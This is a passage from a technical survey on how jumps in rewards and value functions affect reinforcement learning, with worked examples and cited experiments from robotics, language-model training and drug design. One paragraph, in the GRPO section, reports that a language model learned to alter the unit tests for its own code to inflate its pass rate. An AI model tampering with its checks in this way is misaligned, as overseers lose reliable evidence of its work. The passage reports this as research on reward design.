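where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. V jumps by 0.1 at x = 1, by 0.09 at 0.8, by 0.081 at 0.6 and by 0.073 at 0.4. The reward's single jump of 1 has become a staircase of much smaller jumps. The staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, but it rises steadily towards the goal, so it tells the agent which way to go at positions where the reward is flat.

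The swimming task of Gottesman and colleagues, a continuous version of a standard test called riverswim, has the same structure. Each step changes the swimmer's position by a − c, where a is the effort and c is the strength of the current. Unless the small reward on the left is worth turning back for, the best policy is to swim right at maximum effort a_max. If R is the reward for reaching position 1, the optimal value is

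V(s) = R · γ^⌈(1−s)/(a_max−c)⌉.

The Q-function jumps with effort as well as position, because a slightly weaker stroke can make the swimmer take an extra step. The published formula for Q doesn't discount the final step, although the formula for V does. If every step is discounted, Q is γR for an action that reaches the right-hand goal and γ times the value of the next state for an action that reaches neither end.

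Gottesman and colleagues argue that such jumps are the norm in deterministic tasks with continuous states and a goal. Just outside the region from which the agent can reach the goal in one step, it needs at least two, so the value there is at most γ times the value just inside.

They also limit the height of these jumps, using an assumption about travel time. Suppose the agent can get from any state to any nearby state in at most n steps. An agent in the worse of two nearby states can then move to the better one and continue from there, so it loses at most n steps of discounting. If no reward is negative,

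V(better) − V(worse) ≤ (1 − γⁿ) · V(better).

Suppose a swimmer in still water can cover up to 0.2 per stroke. With R = 1, the staircase is the same as the cart's, and n is 1 for states up to 0.2 apart. The bound equals the height of the step both at the goal (0.1) and at x = 0.4 (0.073). If each attempt to reach the better state fails 10% of the time but leaves the agent nearby, the bound rises only from 10% to 11% of the better value. Gottesman and colleagues state the result for Q-values, but the argument fits V more directly, because a Q-value fixes the first action, which may lead away from the better state.

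The bound is useful only if an agent can travel between nearby points in a few steps. If two points on opposite sides of a maze wall are 50 steps apart, the bound at γ = 0.9 allows their values to differ by as much as 99.5% of the higher value.

### What noise does to the jumps

Gottesman and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the swimmer's movements, with a standard deviation of 3% of the maximum effort. This removed the jumps, but the steepest sections were still much steeper than the overall trend.

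If each of the cart's steps of 0.2 has added noise with a standard deviation of 0.006, a cart that starts near 0.8 sometimes reaches 1 and sometimes falls just short, so V rises over a short stretch instead of jumping at 0.8. The steepest slope of V there is about 6, compared with about 0.5 for the overall trend at that point.

More noise makes the value function smoother. Maran and colleagues prove that averaging any bounded function over suitable noise produces a Lipschitz function. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a function with values between 0 and 1, the Lipschitz constant is at most 0.4/σ, and a unit step reaches this limit. A task can therefore have a smooth value function even if its reward function has jumps.

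This works only when the noise affects the reward itself. The cart's reward depends on its current position, which noise in its next move doesn't change, so V still jumps from 0.9 to 1 at x = 1. Harder and Peitz prove that any amount of Gaussian noise in the movement makes the value function differentiable, but for the same reason, their proof requires a differentiable reward. The swimmer's reward depends on where the next stroke ends, so noise averages that reward too.

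The noise needed can also spoil the task. Reducing the slope of a smoothed unit step to 1 takes noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, twice the length of the cart's step. A push to the right would then move the cart left 31% of the time. Maran and colleagues obtain stronger guarantees in imitation learning by adding noise to the expert's actions, but the agent then learns to match a noisy expert, who may perform worse than the original.

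An agent can also add the noise itself by choosing actions at random around a mean. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, show that this averages the Q-function over nearby actions and makes the result smooth even in chaotic tasks. They suggest that policy gradient methods often work on fractal landscapes because the algorithm follows the slope of the averaged function, which exists even if the original function has no slope.

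The averaging follows the same equation as heat spreading through a material, and it removes fast variation first. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a wave that repeats every 0.1 almost disappears, while a wave that repeats every 1 keeps 82% of its height. The averaging removes a narrow peak at the best action along with the unwanted ripples. In a task where the hopper had to stand, Wang and colleagues found that training failed with too little noise and also with too much. They attribute the difficulty of controlling quadrotors (drones with four rotors) to such narrow peaks. The roughness returns if the agent reduces its randomness during training, as it must to end up with a deterministic policy.

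### Why a false Lipschitz constant worked

These results help explain why the algorithm in the swimming experiment did best with a Lipschitz setting of about 1, even though the true constant is infinite. The algorithm uses this setting as L in the Lipschitz bound to calculate an upper limit on the value of each untried state, and it explores where this limit is high.

With a setting of 100, a state 0.01 from a sample could still be better by 1, so the agent has to sample very densely before it can rule anything out. With a setting of 0.1, a value of 0.656 at x = 0.39 in the cart's staircase would limit the value at the goal to 0.72. This is below the true value of 1, so the agent might never try to reach the goal. With a setting of 1, the limit is 1.27, so the goal remains worth exploring.

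The coarse-grained slope, which ignores changes over distances shorter than ℓ, gives a setting of the right size. For the swimmer in still water, take ℓ = 0.2, the length of one stroke. Between a point just below 0.8 and the goal at 1, V rises by 0.19, so the coarse-grained slope is 0.95. Gottesman and colleagues prove that this slope is at most twice the greatest possible step height divided by ℓ, which is 2 × 0.1/0.2 = 1 here. A designer can calculate this limit from the discount factor, the highest possible value and the distance the agent covers in a step, without knowing the value function.

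Using the coarse-grained slope as the Lipschitz constant produces some false limits. In the 2021 version of the paper, Gottesman and colleagues work out that the true value can exceed such a limit by at most 2ℓ times the coarse-grained slope. In the example, that maximum is 0.38, but the actual excess is never more than 0.1, the height of the largest step. In their experiment, the algorithm still learned with errors of this size, but they tested only one algorithm on one task with a single position coordinate.

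Their theoretical guarantee is also limited. It applies to a related algorithm and requires the true constant to be finite and at least twice the coarse-grained slope. Under these conditions, replacing the constant with the slope improves the regret for at least the first 2/(3ℓ) episodes, or about 67 episodes at ℓ = 0.01.

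## Learning a policy when the reward has steps

Policy gradient methods can learn from a reward that has a step without modeling the step. If the agent acts partly at random, its expected reward still changes gradually with the policy's parameters.

### Random actions turn a step into a slope

Let the cart make a single move. The policy aims at a position μ, and the cart lands at μ + σw, where w is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The cart earns 1 if it lands at x = 1 or beyond and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is its probability of success:

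J(μ) = Φ((μ − 1)/σ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Moving the aim slightly to the right makes landing past the threshold slightly more likely, so J rises smoothly. Its slope is φ((μ − 1)/σ)/σ, where φ is the normal density.

The slope can be nonzero but still too small to use. At μ = 0 and σ = 0.5, the cart succeeds 2.3% of the time and the slope is about 0.11. With the same μ and σ = 0.1, the slope is about 10⁻²¹, and the cart would need about 10²³ attempts to succeed once.

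The agent also has to estimate the slope without knowing where the threshold is. Levy and Ermon (2018), in *Deterministic Policy Optimization by Combining Pathwise and Score Function Estimators*, describe the two standard ways of estimating the gradient of an expected value. The score function estimator uses the identity

∇E[r(x)] = E[r(x) · ∇log p(x)],

where p(x) is the probability density of landing at x. For the cart, the term inside the expectation is r(x) · (x − μ)/σ². The formula differentiates the probability of each outcome and only multiplies by the reward, so the agent needs to observe rewards but never their slope.

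At μ = 0 and σ = 0.5, failed attempts contribute nothing to the slope estimate. Successful attempts land at 1.19 on average and contribute about 4.7 each. Since 2.3% of attempts succeed, the average contribution is 0.11, which is the correct slope. But the contributions have a standard deviation of 0.72, so it takes about 175 attempts before the slope is twice its standard error. Levy and Ermon identify this high variance as the estimator's drawback.

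Randomness helps the agent find the reward, but once the agent has found it, the same randomness makes it miss more often. To succeed 95% of the time, the cart must aim at 1.82 if σ = 0.5, but only at 1.16 if σ = 0.1. Overshooting doesn't reduce the reward here, but in practice it often does. If the track ends at x = 2 and the cart gets no reward beyond that point, the best aim is 1.5, which succeeds 68% of the time with σ = 0.5 and almost always with σ = 0.1.

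A policy can learn σ along with μ. While μ is below the threshold, more noise raises the success rate, so the gradient increases σ. Once μ is past the threshold, the gradient decreases it. But at μ = 0 and σ = 0.1, the gradients for both parameters are practically zero, so the agent has to start with a larger σ.

### Methods that differentiate the reward

Levy and Ermon's other estimator, the pathwise derivative, holds each random draw w fixed and calculates how the reward at the cart's landing position, μ + σw, would change if μ moved slightly. The result is always zero, because the reward is flat on both sides of the threshold and no draw puts the cart exactly on it. The true slope is 0.11, so the estimate is wrong even though it has no noise.

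The pathwise method is popular because it usually has much lower variance when the reward is differentiable. Deterministic policy gradients rely on a similar derivative. Here the policy gives a single action π(s) in each state, and the update is

∇J = E[∇π(s) · ∇ₐQ(s, a)], evaluated at a = π(s).

The second factor is the slope of the Q-function with respect to the action. If Q is a step function of the action, this slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist.

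In practice, an algorithm such as DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) uses the slope of a neural network trained to predict Q. The network's predictions are continuous, so they have a slope near a jump, but that slope depends on how the network happened to connect the two sides. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (Na and Lee, 2026) demonstrates the problem on a task that has one state and a single number between −1 and 1 as the action. The reward is 1 in a narrow band around 0.5 and 0 elsewhere. After training, DDPG's predicted values varied irregularly across the actions, and their slopes were noisy.

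Na and Lee replace the slope with an average over perturbed actions. They define a smoothed Q-function by a modified Bellman equation,

Q_σ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[Q_σ(s′, π(s′) + σw)],

in which s′ is the next state and R is the reward. The policy update then becomes

∇J_σ = E[∇π(s) · (ã − π(s)) · Q_σ(s, ã)/σ²], with ã = π(s) + σw.

This update again uses the score function estimator. It moves the policy towards perturbed actions with high predicted values and never differentiates Q_σ. Na and Lee show in their appendix that Q_σ is the ordinary Q-function of a policy that adds Gaussian noise to every action. The advantage over plain trial and error is that the trained network can evaluate 50 perturbed actions per state without the agent having to try them.

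They compared the resulting algorithm, Soft DDPG, with DDPG on seven simulated robots and pendulums. Each task had its usual dense reward, which changes gradually, and a version with steps. In the stepped version, for example, the half-cheetah robot earned 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 per time step, depending on which speed band it was in. The table gives average scores over five runs. Stepped and dense scores are in different units, so the two algorithms can be compared only on the same type of reward.

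| Task | DDPG, steps | Soft DDPG, steps | DDPG, dense | Soft DDPG, dense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 191 | 272 | 1,704 | 3,742 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,599 | 1,698 | 4,276 | 189 |
| Hopper | 15 | 22 | 1,244 | 884 |
| Walker | 13 | 80 | 2,218 | 1,650 |
| Humanoid | 580 | 144 | 2,496 | 438 |
| Inverted pendulum | 10,275 | 10,383 | 893 | 858 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 14,679 | 19,284 | 280 | 9,343 |

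Soft DDPG scored higher than DDPG on six of the seven tasks with stepped rewards and lower on five of the seven with dense rewards. This is what we would expect if averaging helps with jumps but reduces accuracy elsewhere. Some of the leads are small, though. The half-cheetah scores differ by 99, while DDPG's runs had a standard deviation of 350.

A higher score didn't always mean success either. In an additional test on *Mountain Car*, Na and Lee gave the car a reward of 10 the first time it swung back, 20 the first time it passed a point partway to the goal, and 100 for reaching the goal. Soft DDPG averaged 19 and DDPG averaged 15, so neither can have reached the goal often.

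Training on the ant robot collapsed when the noise level σ was 0.001, and worked better at 0.2 than at 0.5. Na and Lee then used 0.2 for every task, so having tuned σ on the ant may partly explain why the ant results are so good. DDPG was the only baseline, so the experiments don't show an advantage over TD3, which already adds noise to the actions in its training targets, or over SAC, which samples its actions from a learned distribution.

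Na and Lee bound the error that smoothing introduces, assuming that the reward is Lipschitz in the action with constant L. The bound is proportional to Lσ/(1 − γ). With one action dimension, σ = 0.2, γ = 0.99 and L = 1, the reward's part of the bound is 20, on a scale where values run from 0 to 100. For the stepped rewards that the method targets, L is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

### Language models trained on checked answers

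A language model chooses each token at random, so its probability of giving a correct reply is a smooth function of its weights, even if the reward requires an exact match. Training needs only the score function estimator, which raises the probability of replies that earned a reward. The jump in reward between the answers "41" and "42" doesn't interfere with this calculation.

Learning is difficult mainly when success is rare, as it was for the cart. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the gradient of p equals p times the average gradient of log-probability over the correct replies, so the gradient is tiny when p is tiny. Language models have a large advantage over the cart with σ = 0.1, because a pretrained model often has a reasonable chance of solving a problem before reinforcement learning begins.

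In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes a group of replies to the same prompt. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training raises the probability of replies with positive advantages. When success is rare and only one of eight replies is correct, that reply gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each.

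If all eight replies fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. At a success rate of 1%, this happens to 0.99⁸, or 92%, of groups. At 10%, it happens to 43% of groups. At the 1% rate, a group would need 69 replies to have an even chance of at least one success. Very easy prompts cause the same loss of signal, since at a success rate of 99% all eight replies are correct 92% of the time.

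Partial credit can restore the signal. Eight programs that all fail a suite of ten tests may still pass between two and seven tests each, and a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed can rank them. But this reward can rank policies differently from the original one. A policy that always passes nine of ten tests gets an average reward of 0.9 under partial credit and 0 under pass-or-fail. A policy that passes all ten tests half the time and none otherwise gets 0.5 under both.

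Recent experiments have combined graded reward terms with binary ones. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) discusses a method by Aggarwal and Welleck that gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for every token by which the reply misses a requested length, so a miss of 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. The model learned to follow the requested length, and across all token budgets it answered more questions correctly than a model with a hard length limit. This is good evidence that a graded term can coexist with a binary one, though the reward for correctness was still binary.

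Such a length term has a side effect in GRPO when every answer in a group is wrong. Replies that miss the target length by 10 and 20 tokens differ in reward by only 0.003, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies this difference to the size that a correct answer would produce. The whole update for that prompt then depends on length.

Partial credit also doesn't stop a model from cheating the check. Xu describes training runs in which OpenAI's o3-mini learned to alter the unit tests for its own code when the grader looked only at pass rates. The rate of attempted cheating reached nearly 80%. Altering the tests would raise a partial-credit score just as well. Training with a stronger grader that penalized tampering produced a model that didn't cheat.

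### Smoother stand-ins for a reward with a step

A designer can also smooth the reward itself. Levy and Ermon consider rewards that are 1 when some quantity h(s) is at least 0, and replace them with the logistic function of k · h(s). This is called a surrogate reward. For the cart, h is x − 1, which gives the logistic curve of sharpness k introduced earlier. Pathwise methods can use the slope of this curve.

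A larger k brings the surrogate closer to the step but makes the pathwise estimate noisier. With μ = 0, σ = 0.5 and k = 1,000, the estimate is correct on average but has a standard deviation of about 4.2 per attempt, because the surrogate has a slope only very near the threshold, where few draws land. That is six times the standard deviation of the score function estimator on the original reward. With k = 10, the standard deviation falls to about 0.4, but the surrogate differs noticeably from the step.

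A surrogate with a gradual slope can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose one policy always stops at x = 0.9, while another reaches 1.2 a quarter of the time and otherwise stays at 0. Their true expected rewards are 0 and 0.25. With k = 10, their expected surrogate rewards are 0.27 and 0.22, so the policy that never succeeds ranks higher. With k = 30, the values are 0.05 and 0.25, and the ranking is correct.

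Levy and Ermon state that for any 0-or-1 reward on a bounded goal region, there is a sequence of smooth surrogate rewards whose best policies approach the true best policy in value. They prove this for deterministic movement and a reward given only at the end of the episode. They surround the goal with smooth bumps that fit ever more tightly, and show that the final positions approach the goal.

A cart can get arbitrarily close to the goal without earning any reward. If it ends at x = 0.99, then 0.999, then 0.9999, and so on, it approaches x = 1 but earns 0 every time. The argument works if each bump reaches its maximum only inside the goal region, because an optimal policy must then end inside that region if it can reach it.

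If the surrogate's expected reward is within ε of the true expected reward for every policy, then the best policy under the surrogate has a true expected reward at most 2ε below the optimum. For the one-move cart with movement noise σ = 0.5, ε is at most about 1.1/k, because only landings near the threshold cause much error. With k = 100, choosing the best aim under the surrogate lowers the success probability by at most 0.022. Without noise, increasing k does not shrink ε, because a policy can land just short of the threshold every time, close enough that the surrogate is wrong by almost 1/2.

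Levy and Ermon used smoothed rewards on three classic control tasks and measured performance on the original rewards. Their algorithm, which combines both estimators with a learned model of the dynamics, can't run without smoothing. It solved a pole-balancing task after 91 units of training data, compared with 279 for A3C, a standard policy gradient method. But A3C did about equally well with smoothed and original rewards, so the improvement probably came from the model of the dynamics.

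Levy and Ermon acknowledge that surrogates are hard to construct for images, where the set of pictures showing a given game score is thin and complicated. Text poses a similar problem, because a designer would need a quantity h that measures how far a wrong proof is from a correct one.

### Spreading a reward over time

Smoothing can also apply to the timing of a reward. Some agents learn a model of their environment, including its rewards, and practice inside that model. If an episode of 100 steps contains a single reward of 1, a model that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of 0.01. A model that predicts the reward one step late has an error of 0.02, because it is wrong at two steps. Training on this error therefore favors never predicting the reward.

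DreamSmooth, a method that Lee, Abbeel and Lee published in 2023, trains the model on rewards averaged over neighboring time steps. A prediction that is slightly early or late then has a lower error than predicting no reward. For example, if the reward of 1 becomes 0.2 at each of five steps, always predicting 0 has an error of 0.002, while predicting the reward one step late has an error of 0.0008. The researchers reported improvements on long tasks with sparse rewards.

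This surrogate, too, can change the best policy, because it gives some of the reward before the agent has done what earns it. If the model learns to predict a reward of 0.2 whenever the cart is at 0.9, a cart that hovers around 0.9 for ten steps collects a total reward of 2 in the model without reaching the finish line.

### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by construction. The designer chooses a potential u(s), a rough guess at how promising each state is, and adds

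γ · u(s′) − u(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over a whole run, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with equal discounting, so all of them cancel except the first. The total added is −u(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. In runs that end, the potential of the final state must be 0.

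For the cart that moves 0.1 per step, a natural potential is minus the distance still to go: x − 1 below the threshold and 0 from there on. With γ = 0.9, a push to the right from 0.8 earns 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.2 = 0.11, and a push to the left earns −0.07. Without shaping, both earn 0. The earlier attempt to reward the cart by its distance to x = 1 changed the task because it penalized positions beyond the threshold. Shaping rewards only the discounted change in potential, so a cart that moves from 0.8 to 0.9 and back collects the same discounted total as one that stands still at 0.8 for two steps.

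A bonus for progress without a matching penalty for going back would reward the cart for moving back and forth. Na and Lee prevented this in their *Mountain Car* task by giving each intermediate bonus only once per episode. Unlike potential-based shaping, however, this rule doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

The ideal potential is the optimal value function. At x = 0.8, a push to the right would then earn 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and a push to the left would earn −0.15, so the agent could identify the best action from the immediate reward alone. A designer who knew the value function would not need to learn a policy, but a rough guess can still help. Shaping leaves the jump at x = 1 in place and gives the agent a direction to follow elsewhere.

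### When a tiny change in the reward changes the policy

So far, smoothness has described how the reward varies between states or actions. This is independent of how the best policy varies when the reward function itself changes. Suppose an agent picks a position x between −1 and 1 and earns cx, which is a smooth function of x. If c changes from 0.001 to −0.001, the reward changes by at most 0.002 at any position, but the best position moves from 1 to −1.

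Xu studies this map from rewards to optimal policies. He measures the distance between two rewards by their largest difference at any state and action. He assumes that the states and actions form compact metric spaces (any finite set qualifies), that γ is below 1, and that rewards and transitions are continuous. The optimal Q-function is then Lipschitz in the reward, with constant 1/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.9 a change of 0.01 in the reward changes each optimal Q-value by at most 0.1.

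The best action isn't always stable in this way. Xu proves that the optimal policy varies continuously with the reward if every state has a single best action under the current reward and under all rewards close to it. If some state has two or more best actions, but finitely many, a rule that picks one of them is discontinuous.

When actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can cause a large change in the policy. Suppose actions a₁ and a₂ tie for best and the rule picks a₁. Raising the Q-value of a₂ by any ε > 0 makes a₂ the only best action. The reward that produces the new Q-values, which can be found by working backwards through the Bellman equation, differs from the old reward by at most (1 + γ)ε. Choosing uniformly at random among the tied actions doesn't help. With m tied actions, the same change shifts a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability, which is 90% for ten actions.

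The condition for continuity, that every state has a single best action, is very strict when the state space is continuous and there are only a few actions. If the best action is "left" in one place and "right" in another, two actions must tie for best somewhere in between, so the condition holds only if the same action is best everywhere. In a finite problem, if the best action's value exceeds every other action's by at least g in every state, no change in the reward smaller than g(1 − γ)/2 can alter the optimal policy.

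Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) are more optimistic. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, they train agents that receive a description of the current reward and must act well without further training, which works only if similar rewards usually need similar policies. In their experience, the best policy changes continuously with the reward except at a few scattered jumps. The reward cx fits this description, since the best position is constant on each side of c = 0. Their claim is compatible with Xu's theorems. The practical question is how often a reward lies near a tie.

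A binary reward gives every correct reply exactly 1, so many replies tie. A tiny bonus for brevity or for a certain format then decides between them, and the policy can switch abruptly. Xu points out that jumps in the reward can't cause this instability in a language model, because every reward on a finite set of texts is formally continuous.

How much such a switch matters depends on what the reward omits. If two rewards differ by at most δ, the best policy for one has a return within 2δ/(1 − γ) of the optimum under the other. In the example with cx, choosing the wrong end of the range reduces the reward by only 0.002. The switch can still be harmful if users care about something that the reward doesn't measure. Xu cites results by Fu and colleagues in which training on correctness alone raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on mathematics problems from 13.6% to 28.4%,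 but lowered the share of replies that met all of the user's other constraints from 16.0% to 10.5%.

### What entropy regularization restores

Entropy regularization rewards randomness by adding τ times the policy's entropy in each state to the objective. The best policy is then unique and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). Actions with nearly equal values get nearly equal probabilities, so the policy no longer jumps from one action to another at a tie.

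Xu proves that this policy is Lipschitz in the reward. If two rewards differ by at most δ, the probability that moves between actions in any state is at most

δ/(2τ(1 − γ)).

This restores continuity, but the constant can be large. With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it is 500, so a change of 0.001 in the reward could still move half of the probability.

If the agent in the cx example can choose only −1 or 1, it picks 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2c/τ)). With τ = 0.1, moving c from −0.001 to 0.001 raises this probability from 49.5% to 50.5%. With τ = 0.001, the same move raises it from 12% to 88%. The policy's jump at c = 0 is replaced by a continuous change that gets steeper as τ shrinks.

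To keep learning stable, the agent sometimes chooses worse actions by design, and for long texts this loses too much reward. If one reply out of 10⁴⁰ is correct and earns 1, a policy with τ = 0.1 gives it a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻³⁶, because the bonus for spreading probability over all the other replies is so large.

Developers of language models therefore usually penalize departures from the starting model instead. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each whole reply by exp(r/τ) and rescales. With a binary reward, all correct replies keep their relative probabilities from the starting model. If the starting model was correct 1% of the time and τ = 0.1, the new policy is correct 99.6% of the time. The map from reward to policy is also continuous, with the same constant of 1/(2τ) for single replies.

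These theorems describe the exact optimum, which training only approximates. Xu tested the idea on a 72-billion-parameter model for text and images, trained with separate reward models for safety, human values and general quality. Slightly modifying the safety reward model led to large changes on a range of safety and values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data.

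However, the experiment compared individual training runs, and Xu notes that results vary randomly from run to run. Without repeated runs of the same setup, one can't tell how much of the difference came from the reward. The theorem also concerns even arbitrarily small changes at an exact tie, whereas a modified reward model may have changed some scores considerably.

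## Smooth and abrupt rewards in control, drug design and pricing

How often rewards jump in practice varies by field. In control, an engineer writes the reward, so anyone can see from the formula where it jumps. In drug design, the reward is a molecular property that chemists have to measure. In pricing, the reward comes from buyers' decisions, and each decision is abrupt even when the average over many buyers is smooth.

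### Control: jumps that engineers write themselves

A controller keeps a measured quantity, such as a vehicle's speed, close to a target. The traditional penalty is e², where e is the difference between the two. It has no jumps or corners, and its slope is 2e, so for errors of up to 5 it is Lipschitz with L = 10. Reinforcement learning researchers borrowed this penalty from the classical theory of linear systems with quadratic costs. Engel and Babuška, in *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*, point out that the literature gives no other reason for the choice.

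Goal regions, collisions and early endings add jumps. Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, give an example from a real machine, a cart on a rail that must swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. They use a cost per step, which the agent tries to keep low, instead of a reward:

| Where the cart is | Cost per step |
| --- | --- |
| At the hard stops at either end of the track | 1, and the episode ends |
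| In a strip just before the hard stops | 0.05 |
| In the middle of the track | from 0.01 (pole hanging down) to 0 (pole upright) |
| Anywhere else | 0.01 |

In the middle of the track, the cost changes gradually with the cosine of the pole's angle. At the border of that area, the size of the jump in cost depends on the pole's angle. The cost rises from 0 to 0.01 if the cart leaves the middle with the pole upright, but doesn't change if the pole is hanging down.

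The largest jump, from 0.05 to 1 at the hard stops, is necessary. With γ = 0.98, a cost of 0.01 at every step forever adds up to 0.5. If the cost of a crash were only 0.3, an agent that had not yet learned to lift the pole would do better to crash immediately and avoid all later costs. Smoothing this jump away could therefore change which behavior is best. The strip before the stops works as a warning, and the cart hit the stops more often when Lange and colleagues left it out. Within 120 episodes, all five training runs with the strip produced a controller that reliably swung the pole up and held it.

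Even when the reward formula is known, the reward's smoothness depends on the metric on states. If the angle runs from −π to π, hanging positions just left and just right of straight down are almost 2π apart. Lange and colleagues instead give the network the cosine and sine of the angle, which are nearly equal for the two positions.

### Hafner and Riedmiller's smooth cost

Two of the same researchers had argued for smooth costs much earlier. Hafner and Riedmiller (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in feedback control*, start from a cost with a step:

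c(e) = 0 if |e| < μ, and C otherwise,

where μ is the tolerance. An agent with this cost learns to get within the tolerance as fast as possible and stay there. But it has no reason to be more precise than that, because every error below μ costs the same. They replace the step with

c(e) = C · tanh²(w|e|), with w = tanh⁻¹(√0.95)/μ, or about 2.18/μ.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 and levels off at 1, and this choice of w makes the cost 95% of C at the edge of the tolerance. For a simulated underwater vehicle, Hafner and Riedmiller set the tolerance to 0.3 meters per second. The cost is then 5% of C at an error of 0.03, 39% at 0.1, and 99.9% at 0.6. Far from the target, each step adds almost the same cost, so the agent can lower its total cost by getting close to the target sooner. Near the target, the cost keeps falling as the error shrinks, which encourages precision.

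Hafner and Riedmiller's second argument is that steps in the cost produce steps in the value function, which neural networks approximate badly, while the smooth cost produces a value function that networks can approximate more accurately. They illustrate this with a sketch of typical value functions. The argument holds only if nearby states don't diverge faster than discounting shrinks later costs. The smooth cost can also be steep. Its maximum slope is about 1.7 · C/μ, so making the tolerance μ ten times smaller makes it ten times steeper.

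### Abrupt and graded rewards on the same task

Recent experiments comparing reward designs only partly support smoothing. *DexWAC* (2026), a system for robot hands, includes a reward model that recognizes when a task is complete. The researchers trained one version on binary targets and another on Gaussian-smoothed targets, then tested both on the same 400 recorded attempts, with 266 successful final states. The smoothed version recognized more of the successes on all eight tasks. But the test didn't count false alarms, so a model that gave every state a high score would have passed. The two versions also differed in their initialization and other training settings, and the researchers warn against crediting the smoothing alone.

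Robot pivoting, in which an arm tilts an object against a wall, gave the opposite result. *Learning Pivoting Manipulation with Force and Vision Feedback Using Optimization-based Demonstrations* (2025) compares linear and quadratic reward terms, neither of which has a jump. When the simulated physics stayed the same in every episode, the policy trained with the linear term completed the task and the one trained with the quadratic term failed. The researchers suspect that the quadratic term gave too little information early in training. When the physics varied between episodes, the linear term alone did much worse, and the two terms together worked best.

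Adding a threshold can even help learning. In *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a flying robot learns to hook an object while being penalized for abrupt changes in its actions. When the penalty applied to every change, larger weights on it prevented learning. When it applied only above a threshold, the robot completed the task at all three weights tested, including a weight of 2.0, compared with a total of 0.6 for the hooking reward. The penalty was flat below the threshold, so the robot could explore without being penalized for small changes.

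In *VisFly-Lab* (2026), drones learn to race through gates using methods that differentiate through a simulator. They receive a binary reward for each gate passed, which has no useful slope. Final performance in racing and landing clearly improved when the training signal included an estimate from a learned value function, which does have a slope. The researchers compare the binary reward with smooth approximations by counting gates passed, because the rewards are on different scales.

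Graded rewards do better in such comparisons at least partly because the abrupt rewards are sparse. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a vision-language model to mark points on an image. The abrupt reward is 1 if the mark is less than 10 units from the correct point and 0 otherwise. The graded reward is max(0, 1 − distance/T), where T is a tolerance. Switching to the graded reward raised use of the marking tool from 0.23 to 0.643 calls per sample. If T is greater than 10, however, the graded reward gives partial credit to some marks that the abrupt reward scores as 0, so it may have helped because its window was wider, not because it was gradual. These figures measure how often the model used the tool, not how accurately.

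Na and Lee's robot tasks have a similar complication. When they replaced dense rewards with stepped ones, they also removed the terms for control effort, so the two versions differ in more than whether the reward jumps. Together, these experiments support the claim that an agent needs guidance far from the goal more strongly than the claim that jumps themselves do harm.

### Drug design: cliffs between similar molecules

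In drug design, an agent proposes molecules, and a large part of the true reward is potency. A molecule is more potent if less of it is needed to act on its target, usually a protein. Laboratories report a concentration, such as the inhibitory constant Kᵢ, and chemists convert it to pKᵢ = −log₁₀ Kᵢ. One unit on this scale is a tenfold difference in potency.

Much of drug discovery relies on the assumption that similar molecules have similar potencies. An activity cliff is an exception, a pair of molecules with similar structures but very different potencies. Dablander, Hanser and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring QSAR Models for Activity-Cliff Prediction*, show two molecules that block factor Xa, a protein involved in blood clotting. Adding one oxygen atom and its hydrogen to the first molecule gives the second, which is almost 1,000 times as potent. Such a change can alter the molecule's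 shape, or how or where it attaches to the protein.

Chemists often measure similarity with fingerprints, which list the small groups of atoms that a molecule contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of groups they share divided by the number that occur in either. If two molecules share 45 groups out of 50, their similarity is 0.9 and their distance is 0.1. With potency on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a tenfold difference between them gives a slope of 1/0.1 = 10. A cliff is formally a steep region instead of a jump, because molecules of limited size form a finite set. The difference hardly matters for a learner, because there may be no molecule in between to test.

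### How often similar molecules behave alike

Dablander and colleagues counted cliffs among matched molecular pairs, which are molecules that share a core and differ at one site. They defined a cliff as a difference of at least a factor of 100. These are the shares for their three targets:

| Target | Similar pairs | Within a factor of 10 | Between 10 and 100 | 100 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
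| Dopamine receptor D2 | 35,484 | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| Factor Xa | 21,292 | 69% | 22% | 9% |
| SARS-CoV-2 main protease | 12,594 | 82% | 14% | 4% |

Across all three targets, 81% of similar pairs have potencies within a factor of 10 of each other, which is evidence that potency is mostly smooth. But if log potencies were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit (a factor of 10), 52% of randomly chosen pairs would also be that close. Similarity would then still help predict potency, but less than the 81% alone suggests.

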